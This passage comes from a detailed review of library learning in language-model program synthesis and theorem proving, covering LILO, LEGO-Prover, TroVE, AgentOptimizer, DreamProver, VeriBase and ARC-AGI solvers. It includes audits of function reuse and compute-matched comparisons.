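LILO's library also did better than the one extracted afterwards from the solutions of the language model and search, possibly because building the library during training leads to better functions. The string-editing result is more informative on this point than the LOGO result, because the two systems had solved almost the same share of string-editing test problems. On LOGO, LILO had solved more problems, which may have given Stitch better programs to work from.

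### Could a language model replace the compressor?

Grand and colleagues tried using GPT-4 instead of Stitch to build the library. They gave both the same solved programs, with up to 30 at a time for GPT-4. Only 19% of the functions GPT-4 proposed were valid code, and its functions were often trivial. Stitch's libraries shortened the collection of programs by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, while GPT-4's barely shortened it. Grand and colleagues concluded that language models were better at writing programs than at compressing them.

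This result is from 2023 and concerns an unusual notation, so it may not apply to current models writing Python. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, GPT-5.2 completed both series of patterns without a compressor. It wrote its own helper functions in Python, with up to five rounds of corrections per pattern.

Several later systems also let a language model propose the shared parts. *DreamProver* (2026) applies a cycle like DreamCoder's to mathematical proofs. A language model divides a theorem into smaller claims, and the system groups similar claims and generalises them into lemmas for later proofs. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) has a language model define high-level actions for a planner, such as eating an object that has not yet been eaten. Without a few simple examples in its prompt, the model tends to define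 actions that are too detailed or too broad.

### What applies to newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of LILO with a newer language model. The closest extension is *ReGAL* (2024), which uses a language model to refactor Python programs, including ones that make LOGO drawings. It quotes LILO's results from the search without descriptions, but only as a rough reference, because the programming language and the model differ. *Leroy* (2024) extends automatic extraction of shared functions to Python, a next step that Grand and colleagues had proposed. But Leroy doesn't write programs, so its results can't show whether a library helps solve new problems.

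LILO's finding about names probably still holds to some extent. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on predicting a program's output. Replacing meaningful names generally lowered their accuracy, even though the programs behaved the same way. Some of the benefit of familiar names seems to come from memory. When a known problem had a new correct answer, the models sometimes gave the old one, but they made this mistake much less often when the names were hidden.

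Wrong names may be worse than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading names harmed older code models' performance more than random strings did. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. A library like LILO's could therefore pass a naming error on to later programs, even if a newer model writes them.

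The size of LILO's gain on LOGO is less likely to carry over. Codex had to learn an unfamiliar language from the 20 to 40 examples that fitted in its prompt, and it couldn't see the drawings. Newer models can read much longer prompts and many can process images, so the version without a library would probably do better today. It is also uncertain whether language models reuse learned functions in other domains. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) disputes that they do in a system that proves theorems.

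## LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer: are the learned functions reused?

LILO uses a compressor to choose library functions, so it keeps only code that several programs share. LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer, all published in 2024, have no compressor. In these systems, a language model writes the functions and later receives them in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. All three scored higher than baselines without a library. Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then investigated whether the systems reused their functions, and whether the gains remained when the baselines had the same budget.

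### LEGO-Prover: a library of proved lemmas

In mathematics, the counterpart of a library function is a lemma, a proved statement that other proofs can use. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas for Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested it on miniF2F, which has 488 problems ranging from basic algebra to olympiad questions. For each problem, the system receives a formal statement and a proof in English, and has to turn the English proof into a formal one.

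LEGO-Prover runs two processes at the same time. One of them, the prover, prompts the model to rewrite the English proof as a series of steps and to propose lemmas that might help. It then searches the library for similar lemmas and includes them in a prompt for a complete formal proof. Any new lemmas that pass Isabelle's checks go into the library, and those that fail go onto a list of requests.

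Meanwhile, the evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites lemmas already in the library to make them more general, for example by replacing a fixed number with a parameter.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and allowed 100 attempts per problem. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, about half of which were rewritten versions of others. Given English proofs written by people, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system. On the other half of miniF2F, it solved 55.3% with its library and 50.4% without. The gap widened from 3.3 percentage points after 50 attempts to 4.9 after 100, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that the growing library was becoming more useful.

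One of their examples shows how specific a lemma can be. LEGO-Prover retrieved the lemma that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, and used it to prove that 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x). The second inequality is a rearrangement of the first, so the lemma supplies most of the proof, but few other problems would need it.

Wang and colleagues inspected 135 solved problems and found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. In about half of these cases the model had copied the lemma directly, and in the rest it had written a new lemma by imitation. This is evidence that the model used the retrieved lemmas, but it doesn't show whether the same lemma helped with more than one problem.

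### TroVE and AgentOptimizer: libraries of Python functions

TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) answers a stream of questions by writing Python programs, without being given the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five must import functions from the library, five must create a new function, and five use only ordinary Python. TroVE runs them all and chooses the most common answer. Among the programs that gave this answer, it selects the one with the fewest operations. If that program defines a new function, TroVE adds the function to the library.

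After every 200 questions, TroVE removes any function with fewer than ½ log₁₀ n uses, where n is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions the limit is 1.5, so a function needs at least two uses to stay.

With Code Llama, a small open model, TroVE scored higher than direct programming on all 11 datasets. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 12% to 20%. These figures come from the best of five runs. People also checked TroVE's solutions 31% faster and 13% more accurately than the baselines', so libraries may have a benefit that solve rates don't measure.

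AgentOptimizer learns from a separate training set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*, treat an agent's functions like the parameters of a neural network. The agent tries to solve the training problems, and GPT-4 then reads a record of the attempts and adds, revises or removes functions. AgentOptimizer undoes the changes if the training score falls, and stops after several updates in a row without improvement.

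Zhang and colleagues used 20 training problems and 80 test problems for each of the seven subjects in MATH. One of their agents, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and running code. It improved most in precalculus, where it solved 62.5% of the test problems after training, up from 53.8%, or seven more problems. In algebra, it solved one problem fewer than before training.

### How often the solutions reuse a function

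In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si searched the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers released. In the successful attempts, the prover's prompts included 1,233 lemmas. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search by name alone, which allows for changes in a lemma's text, found six lemmas that the prover reused once each.

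The most extensive audit, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026) by Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models. Across all five, the prompts of successful attempts included 1,583 lemmas. Of these, 346 appeared by name in at least one solution, but only four appeared in more than one. *LLM Library Learning Fails* explains that one of those four does not count as reuse, because GPT-4o-mini had used the lemma in a faulty step that an automatic correction then replaced.

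How often TroVE reuses its learned functions depends on the kind of question. In the 2024 audit's run on MATH, correct solutions reused learned functions (`is_prime` and `is_perfect_square`) only three times in 3,201 questions. On TabMWP, a set of maths questions about tables, the 2026 audit found thousands of reuses. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correct solutions reused `sum_column` 2,326 times over three runs.

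Most of TroVE's functions are trivial, however. In a random sample of three, one function divides two numbers and rounds down, and another checks whether a number is a multiple of 12. The third, `is_cube`, is wrong because it checks whether x³ = x, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1.

AgentOptimizer's functions are more substantial, such as one that calculates the volume and lateral surface area of a cone. Because these functions come from separate training problems, the audit counts any use in a correct test solution as reuse. On geometry problems with GPT-4o, it found 44 reuses across 154 correct solutions. The functions reused most often had general names such as `solve_math_problem_fixed`. Four functions for specific calculations, such as the area of a triangle, were each reused once.

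### Do old lemmas help as examples?

A model may benefit from a lemma without copying it. Wang and colleagues had argued that many of LEGO-Prover's lemmas were useful as reference examples. To test this, the 2026 audit measures how much of a lemma survives in a proof:

soft use = length of the longest common subsequence of the lemma and the proof ÷ length of the lemma

Roughly, this is the share of the lemma's words and symbols that appear in the proof in the same order, even with other text between them. If a lemma has 50 words and symbols and 35 of them appear in order, it scores 0.7. Soft reuse means that a lemma scores above a chosen threshold in two or more proofs.

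At a threshold of 0.7, there was almost no soft reuse. At the threshold where soft reuse reached zero, 30% to 40% of the solved problems still showed soft use of a lemma. One lemma scored 0.96 in a proof about the product of the numbers 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k), but it was too specialised to help in other proofs.

Some similarity between lemmas and solutions is inevitable because they are all written in the same formal language. So Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also scored lemmas that were in the library but never appeared in the prompt. Lemmas in the prompt were more likely than these to closely resemble one solution, as we would expect if the model used them, but no more likely to closely resemble two.

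To look for paraphrases, the researchers also compared the meanings of lemmas and proofs, using a model that turns texts into vectors. A reusable lemma should be close in meaning to at least two proofs, but similarity fell sharply between the closest proof and the second closest. None of these tests can detect whether a lemma helped without leaving a trace in the finished proof, so the researchers also tried preventing problems from sharing lemmas.

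### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

The audit compares LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, which turns an English proof into a formal one without a library. A LEGO-Prover attempt costs about 6 to 14 times as much, because the prover makes more calls to the model and the evolver runs alongside it. The table shows both systems with the same number of attempts, followed by LEGO-Prover with fewer attempts to match the baseline's cost. For the two open models, cost means the total number of tokens:

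| Model | LEGO-Prover | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover at about the baseline's cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% ($125) | 23.1% ($23) | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% ($218) | 19.4% ($17) | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.6% (109 million) | 20.8% (7 million) | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% ($70) | 35.9% ($12) | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% (243 million) | 8.2% (41 million) | 15.7% |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover does better with every model except GPT-4o-mini. At equal cost, it has a clear lead only with Llama 3.1. The first three rows use a tenth or a fifth of the test problems, so small differences mean little. LEGO-Prover's remaining advantage with GPT-4o, 0.7 percentage points, is about a third of one problem.

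Reducing the number of attempts could put LEGO-Prover at a disadvantage, because its library needs time to grow. With GPT-4o, for example, it had only nine attempts per problem instead of 50. The researchers therefore also matched costs by giving Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. Draft-Sketch-Prove then generally did as well as LEGO-Prover or better, though the researchers couldn't afford a full comparison with o3-mini. With Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover again did better, but the extra attempts closed more than half of the gap.

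Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then ran LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 on the full test set without letting problems share lemmas. It could still propose, prove and refine lemmas for the problem it was working on. It solved 30.9% of the problems this way, compared with 29.0% when lemmas were shared. LEGO-Prover does have an advantage with this model, but it doesn't come from reuse. They suggest that Llama 3.1 may be better at refining code than at writing a proof in one go.

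This is a better control than the one in the original LEGO-Prover paper, which removed the evolver along with the library and so used less computation.

The audit's LEGO-Prover runs scored well below the published 50.0%. The researchers could not explain the gap, and changing the prompts made no difference. But the same lack of reuse appears in the original logs, so the lower scores don't account for it.

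### TroVE and AgentOptimizer at equal cost

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave TroVE's baseline the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE. The baseline's accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%, higher than TroVE's published 20%.

They also found a mistake in TroVE's code. The program chose one answer from each group of five and then voted among those three, whereas the paper describes a single vote among all 15. Correcting this raised TroVE's accuracy in their own runs from 22% to 25%. Its remaining lead of one percentage point was not statistically significant.

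The 2026 audit extended this comparison to a second model and three sets of questions about tables. The first seven rows are subjects from MATH, and "direct" means programming without a library at roughly equal cost:

| Questions | Code Llama, TroVE | Code Llama, direct | Llama 3.1, TroVE | Llama 3.1, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 29.1% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 40.1% |
| Counting | 26.9% | 23.6% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
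| Geometry | 7.7% | 8.4% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Intermediate algebra | 12.9% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Number theory | 29.6% | 28.0% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Prealgebra | 32.3% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 49.0% |
| Precalculus | 20.4% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| TabMWP | 40.1% | 45.4% | 57.2% | 64.1% |
| WTQ | 14.7% | 18.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| HiTab | 16.2% | 17.1% | 22.3% | 23.5% |

TroVE is ahead on four sets with Code Llama, but on only one with Llama 3.1. Its gains don't match how often it reuses functions. Its largest lead is in precalculus, where it learned only one function across both models and all the runs the audit examined for reuse. On TabMWP, where it reused functions thousands of times, it is five to seven points behind.

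Some of TroVE's successes may come from its three different prompts, since trying several approaches can help even when the library is empty. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that TroVE's 15 attempts produced an average of 5.5 different answers per question, compared with 4.8 for the baseline, and the difference was largest in precalculus. Each prompt also solved some problems that the other two missed.

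AgentOptimizer did no better than its baseline even with a larger budget. On geometry with GPT-4o, it solved 64.2% of the problems for $11.22, including training, while the baseline solved 66.3% for $1.28. With GPT-4o-mini, both solved 60.0%, but AgentOptimizer cost $0.77 and the baseline $0.09. Most of the extra cost came from training, but AgentOptimizer typically also cost 17% to 40% more during testing because the model had to read the library. The original gains were with GPT-4, and the functions may have been less useful to the newer models.

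### Why extra attempts can look like library learning

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem at each attempt. A baseline that makes one attempt per round has a 9.6% chance of success within 10 rounds and a 39.5% chance within 50. Another system uses six times the resources per round, which we assume is equivalent to making six attempts. Its chances are 45.3% within 10 rounds and 95.1% within 50. The gap grows from 36 to 56 percentage points, although neither system has a library.

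The widening gap between LEGO-Prover with and without its library is weak evidence that the library was becoming more useful, because the evolver was also doing more work with every round, and the version without a library had no evolver.

The 2026 audit found that comparing systems by rounds or steps is common in this field. Papers on the Minecraft agent Voyager and on DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own Python functions, make this kind of comparison. DynaSaur's developers reported leading results on a test of general assistants even though the agent rarely reused its functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that extra computation would explain both findings.

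A sound test has to count the compute used to create the library and to read it in every prompt. Comparing systems at several compute budgets also helps, because a library may be too small to be useful at first. If building the library takes B units of compute and it saves s units on each later problem, it recovers the initial compute after B/s problems. A library that takes a lot of compute to build can therefore be worthwhile if it is used many times, but not if, like AgentOptimizer's, it also increases the compute needed for each later problem without improving accuracy.

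A comparison at equal budgets can't by itself show that a gain comes from reuse, as LEGO-Prover's results with Llama 3.1 demonstrate. Researchers also need to count how often successful solutions reuse learned functions, and to test a version of the system that does everything except share functions between problems.

Reuse also requires problems that have something in common. In the 2024 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that MATH was unsuitable because its questions are so varied and Python's existing libraries already contain most of what they have in common. The 2026 audit recommends creating test problems from a known library, so that researchers can check whether a system rediscovers it.

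Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out library learning with language models. They suggest combining the models with a symbolic refactoring method, as LILO does, or training them specifically to build libraries.

### DreamProver: fewer and more general lemmas

The evidence of reuse is much stronger for DreamProver, the 2026 system based on DreamCoder's cycle. Xujie Si, who co-wrote the audits, also helped supervise this project. DreamProver works in Lean, another proof assistant, and keeps fewer than 100 lemmas for each area of mathematics, so the library can fit in every prompt. When the library is full, DreamProver discards the lemmas that its proofs have used least.

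The researchers trained DreamProver on about 100 theorems per area and then tested it on others. *DreamProver* reports how often the test proofs used its lemmas:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

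The lemmas clearly transfer to new theorems. In inequalities, each lemma used in the test proofs appears 2.7 times on average. Reuse among the test theorems is less common in the other two areas. In number theory, for example, 37 uses are spread over 29 lemmas, so at least 21 lemmas appear only once. Many of the lemmas are well-known results, such as Fermat's little theorem.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the same proving method solved 55 inequality problems without a library and 104 with one. A version that retrieved lemmas from a large collection, much as LEGO-Prover does, solved 61. These comparisons suggest that a small library of general lemmas is much more useful than a large library of specific ones. The published token counts omit the version without a library, so the comparison is not fully compute-matched.

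They do cover Hilbert, a system that divides theorems into smaller claims but doesn't keep a library between problems. Hilbert proved 89 inequalities, 16 theorems in number theory and 17 in combinatorics. During testing, DreamProver's models generated 30% to 45% fewer tokens than Hilbert's.

When the output from training on 100 theorems per area is included, the published averages imply that DreamProver's total output was still about 5% lower than Hilbert's for inequalities and number theory. For combinatorics it was about 45% higher, because the training output was spread over only 43 test problems. These figures exclude the text that the models had to read, including the library.

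### VeriBase: code together with theorems about it

VeriBase builds libraries for verifying software, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. These proofs can be much longer than the programs. Engineers wrote more than 200,000 lines of proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 7,500 lines of code.

In *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent first solves thousands of programming tasks in Lean, then generalises both the programs and their proofs. For example, one solution contains a function that inserts a number into a list sorted by last digit. The agent generalises it to any sorting rule, and does the same for the theorem that no elements get lost or added.

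VeriBase keeps a piece of code or a theorem only if it resembles those from at least three tasks. It then merges overlapping functions and updates the theorems that depend on them, and Lean checks the result. It built a general library of 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems from 4,191 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with three language models on three sets of new tasks, allowing 30 minutes per task. Average success rose from 63.0% without a library to 73.0% with the general library. When they added a second library built from tasks similar to those in each test, the average reached 78.5%.

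With both libraries, the models produced 661 correct solutions, 130 more than without them. Of these, 117 explicitly refer to library code and 173 to library theorems. At least 83 refer to both, so at most 207, just under a third, contain an explicit reference. More solutions may have used the libraries, because the count misses some indirect uses. The count also doesn't measure how often each function was reused, or how many of the extra solutions depended on one.

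In one case, VeriBase learned a function for finding the largest number in a list, along with two theorems about it, from a task about chairs in a waiting room. The language model GLM 5.2 later used all three in a different task, about overlapping intervals, and finished in 213 seconds. Without a library, it had run out of time.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what GLM 5.2 could search while solving 100 competitive-programming tasks:

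| Material available to the model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| None | 69% |
| Original solutions | 72% |
| Full library without generalisation | 71% |
| Generalised pieces without merging | 65% |
| Library theorems without code | 74% |
| Library code without theorems | 75% |
| Full library | 85% |

VeriBase built its libraries from the original solutions, but the solutions themselves helped much less than the libraries did. Much of the benefit therefore comes from turning the knowledge in them into general functions and theorems. Without merging, the library of generalised pieces had nearly three times as many entries and led to a lower score than using no library at all, which is another example of the utility problem.

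Every version had the same time limit. With both libraries, GLM 5.2 cost 14% to 33% less per task and solved more tasks on every test, so higher spending during testing can't explain its gains. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 27% to 58% more per task with both libraries.

Building the general library cost about $431, and the three specialised ones cost another $201. The total is slightly more than the cost of running the models on all the test tasks without a library. The same total budget would therefore have allowed a baseline about twice as much per task. Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison. With GLM 5.2, the libraries saved an average of about 24 cents per task, so they would recover their cost after roughly 2,600 tasks, even without counting the extra tasks solved.

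## ARC-AGI puzzles: a DreamCoder-style program library with a language model

ARC-AGI, the collection of puzzles on which Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried DreamCoder, looks well suited to a learned library. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up new rules from a few examples. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids on average. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

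Here is a tiny puzzle of this kind, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```text
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      4 0 2     0 0 0      0 7 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 2      1 0 0  →  ?
5 0 0     5 3 0      0 0 2     4 0 2      0 7 0
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns. A Python program for this rule is short:

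```python
def fall(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        coloured = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        columns.append([0] * (len(column) - len(coloured)) + coloured)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) points out that each puzzle has its own rule. A finished program for one puzzle will therefore rarely solve another. But the rules draw on the same basic ideas, such as counting, symmetry and gravity. If the rule of a second puzzle is to let the cells fall and then mirror the grid, a system that already has `fall` only needs to write the mirroring step.

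This should matter most on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025 in which many puzzles combine several rules. People can solve these puzzles without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each one.

Several researchers have written the shared operations by hand. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave DreamCoder 77 of them, and it solved 4.5% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) used 41 operations. A small language model proposed programs and a genetic search improved them. The system solved 6 of 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but its operations could not express some rules.

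### Pang's library of whole programs

Eric Pang avoided this problem in 2025 by starting with ordinary Python and an empty library. Pang's system handles each puzzle in four steps:

1. It runs every program in the library on the puzzle's examples and scores the results.
2. It selects two promising programs and puts them in a prompt, along with the examples and the differences between each program's output and the correct grids.
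3. Grok-4, a language model from xAI, reasons about the puzzle and writes a new program.
4. The system tests the new programs and adds the best one to the library, even if it doesn't solve the puzzle.

Each library program gets two scores, one for the examples it solves completely and one for its average share of correct cells. The second score gives credit for partial success, but it can mislead. In the falling puzzle, a program that returns the grid unchanged gets 7 of 9 cells right in the first example and 5 of 9 in the second, for an average of 67%.

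The system adds the two scores to get a total s for each program, and then draws programs at random with these probabilities:

probability of choosing program i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If both scores range from 0 to 1, `fall` has a total of 2 on its own puzzle and the do-nothing program has 0.67, so the system is about 3.8 times as likely to choose `fall`. Pang preferred this weighted random choice to always taking the highest-scoring program because it gives the language model more variety.

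Before the test, Pang ran the system once on 1,000 public training puzzles. This added 538 programs to the library, fewer than one per puzzle because some requests timed out or returned invalid code. The system then went through the test puzzles twice and wrote five programs per puzzle each time, for a total of ten model calls per puzzle. An earlier system by Jeremy Berman had written up to 500 programs per puzzle, and one by Ryan Greenblatt about 8,000, although both used older models.

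### What remains of DreamCoder

Pang modelled the system on DreamCoder, and both work on new puzzles with a library that grows out of earlier ones.

But Pang's system has no compression step, so it stores programs whole. If it solves the falling puzzle and then the one that combines falling with mirroring, the library contains two complete programs, each with its own copy of the falling code. DreamCoder would try to turn that code into a shared function. The entries in Pang's library are finished solutions and drafts, not functions extracted from several programs, although ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, calls it a "program abstraction library".

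The library therefore has no layers in DreamCoder's sense. Grok-4's prompt includes earlier programs, so a new program may contain ideas from an old one without calling it. This makes reuse hard to count. LEGO-Prover similarly put earlier lemmas in the model's prompt, and the audits found almost no reuse.

The scores and the language model together replace DreamCoder's recognition model. Pang also tried a neural network for choosing programs and got promising results, but left it out because of the competition's time limit. The system has no dreaming phase, since Grok-4's weights never change.

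This design avoids a problem in DreamCoder, where each new function adds options to the search. The prompt contains two library programs whether the library has 50 or 500, and running the others on a few small grids takes little compute. The hard part becomes choosing those two programs, because a useful program doesn't help if the system leaves it out.

### How much did the library contribute?

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system from the same period that used the same language model but didn't carry anything over from one puzzle to the next. It wrote instructions in plain English instead of Python, because Berman had found that many ARC-AGI-2 rules led to long and fragile Python code.

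Berman's system starts by having Grok-4 write 30 sets of instructions for solving a puzzle. To test each set, other copies of Grok-4 follow it on the examples, and the system compares their grids with the correct ones. If no set gets every example right, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately. If that also fails, it uses the best five together to write five new sets, for a total of up to 40 sets.

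The table compares the two systems with Grok-4 on its own, using figures that Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists for the model:

| System | Kept between puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok-4 alone | Nothing | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% |
| Pang | Python programs | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% |
| Berman | Nothing | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% |

Pang's system solved about ten percentage points more than Grok-4 alone on both versions, but on ARC-AGI-1 it cost two and a half times as much. It also made ten attempts and tested each program, both of which help even without a library. Berman's system, which also used Grok-4, scored slightly higher without stored solutions.

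The library might still explain why Pang's system was cheaper. But Berman's system made up to four times as many attempts, and its English instructions were expensive to test. With three examples per puzzle, testing 40 sets of instructions takes 120 further calls to the model, whereas running a Python program costs almost nothing.

Pang's preliminary experiments on 40 training puzzles don't settle the question either. They compared language models, ways of choosing library programs, and prompts with and without the differences between actual and correct outputs. Using newer models and including the output differences in prompts both helped a lot. Pang didn't report a run without the library or count how often solutions contained code from it.

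By the second round, the library includes the model's own first draft for the puzzle, which may well score higher than programs written for other puzzles. If the system selects that draft, the model is revising its earlier work, much as in Berman's system, rather than using anything it learned elsewhere. A good control would let the model see its drafts for the current puzzle but hide programs written for other puzzles. Filling the library also took about 1,000 calls, or about eight per puzzle when spread over the 120 puzzles of an ARC-AGI-2 test set, on top of the ten per puzzle made during the test.

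Later work confirms that a system can gain a lot without remembering anything between puzzles. In Moghe and Chin's tests, the open model DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, solved 15.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in a single direct attempt. They raised this to 67.25%, at $0.62 per puzzle, by having several agents look for patterns before another wrote the program. That agent could request a new search if its program failed. Gains may be smaller for models like Grok-4 that already reason at length, but ARC Prize reports a large gain for Gemini 3 Pro. A system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines the model's answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to about $30 per puzzle.

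### SOAR: storing experience in the model

Another way to learn from earlier puzzles is to retrain the language model on them. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, which alternates between searching for programs and training the model on the results.

For each puzzle, the model writes about 3,000 Python programs and then makes about 3,000 attempts to improve the promising ones. SOAR takes a vote over the outputs of all these programs, giving more weight to those that solve more of the examples. It submits the two grids with the most support, since the rules allow two answers.

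Most of the programs are wrong, but SOAR can still learn from them. A program that moves cells to the right when it was supposed to make them fall is a correct solution to a different puzzle. SOAR runs the program on the original input grids and uses its outputs as the answers to this new puzzle. DreamCoder creates its fantasies in much the same way, but it runs random programs from its library instead of failed solutions.

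With 400 training puzzles and 6,000 programs for each, this produces 2.4 million pairs of puzzles and solutions. SOAR keeps up to 50 per puzzle, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate, to add variety. It then trains the model to minimise the average of

−log P(program | puzzle)

so that the model becomes more likely to write that program when it sees that puzzle. SOAR also trains the model on successful corrections, which teaches it to repair programs as well as write them.

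The open models that Pourcel and colleagues used solved 1% to 2% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles without search, and 14% to 26% with it. Four rounds of training added 10 to 19 percentage points. Further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3 to 5 points, and the final system solved 52%.

These results are better evidence than Pang's that experience helps, because Pourcel and colleagues compared each model before and after it learned from its own programs. But they don't show whether retraining works better than a library. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, notes that SOAR's models write programs without reasoning first, whereas Pang and Berman used a strong reasoning model.

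Storing experience as code lets people read, test, correct or delete a function, and give it to a newer model. A mistake in a model's weights is much harder to find and remove. Pang could also use a library with Grok-4, which was only available as a service, while SOAR needs models whose weights it can change.

On the other hand, a retrained model doesn't have to select the right program from a library or use part of its prompt for it. It can also learn things that are hard to write as a function, such as which ideas to try first and how to correct typical mistakes. DreamCoder both grew a library and trained a recognition model. SOAR also keeps its programs, but only as training data, which could in principle be used to train a different model later.

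Neither method guarantees that what the system stores is correct. In Dyachenko's experiment, nine programs reproduced every example, but three of them gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A library that accepts programs because they fit the examples will contain some wrong programs like these. SOAR can't identify all of them when it trains on test puzzles, because the answers are hidden.

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

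Scores have risen sharply since 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in results published on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% for a system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro without those limits.

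Much of the progress came from better language models. In 2025, Pang's system used a library and solved 26.0% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $3.97 each. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the newer open model Qwen3.8-27B solves 42.4% of them without a library at $0.45 each, about a ninth of the cost. ARC-AGI-1 is easier, and Moghe and Chin used it mainly to test how much a cheap model can achieve.

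Code remains a common way to solve the puzzles, despite Berman's switch to English. The startup Confluence Labs reports scoring 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, at $11.77 per puzzle, with programs written by language models. But a system can write programs without building a library of them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes coding agents that write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent that then checks and revises their answers. This system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In summarizing its design, Frieder mentions no functions shared between puzzles. News coverage of Chen's win doesn't explain whether the winning system used a library.

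The newer models may also have learned from ARC puzzles during training, as SOAR does on a much smaller scale. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colours, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the numbers. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity is raising scores, but doesn't know by how much. A system without an explicit library may therefore still be drawing on many earlier puzzles.

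Stored code has a clearer role in ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent has to discover the rules and goal of an interactive game. An agent needs the same knowledge repeatedly within one game, whereas each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has a new rule. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files so that they can continue after filling their context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

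## Voyager and agent skills: libraries kept by agents

Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, kept a library of programs that it could reuse in new worlds, whereas Frieder's agents keep scripts for use within a single game. Minecraft suits such a library because players have to make simple tools before they can get the materials for better ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe a system in which GPT-4 plays by writing JavaScript programs. It starts with primitives such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and then repeats five steps:

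1. GPT-4 proposes a goal that suits the agent's possessions, its surroundings and its record of successes and failures.
2. The system makes a rough plan and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions are closest to it in meaning.
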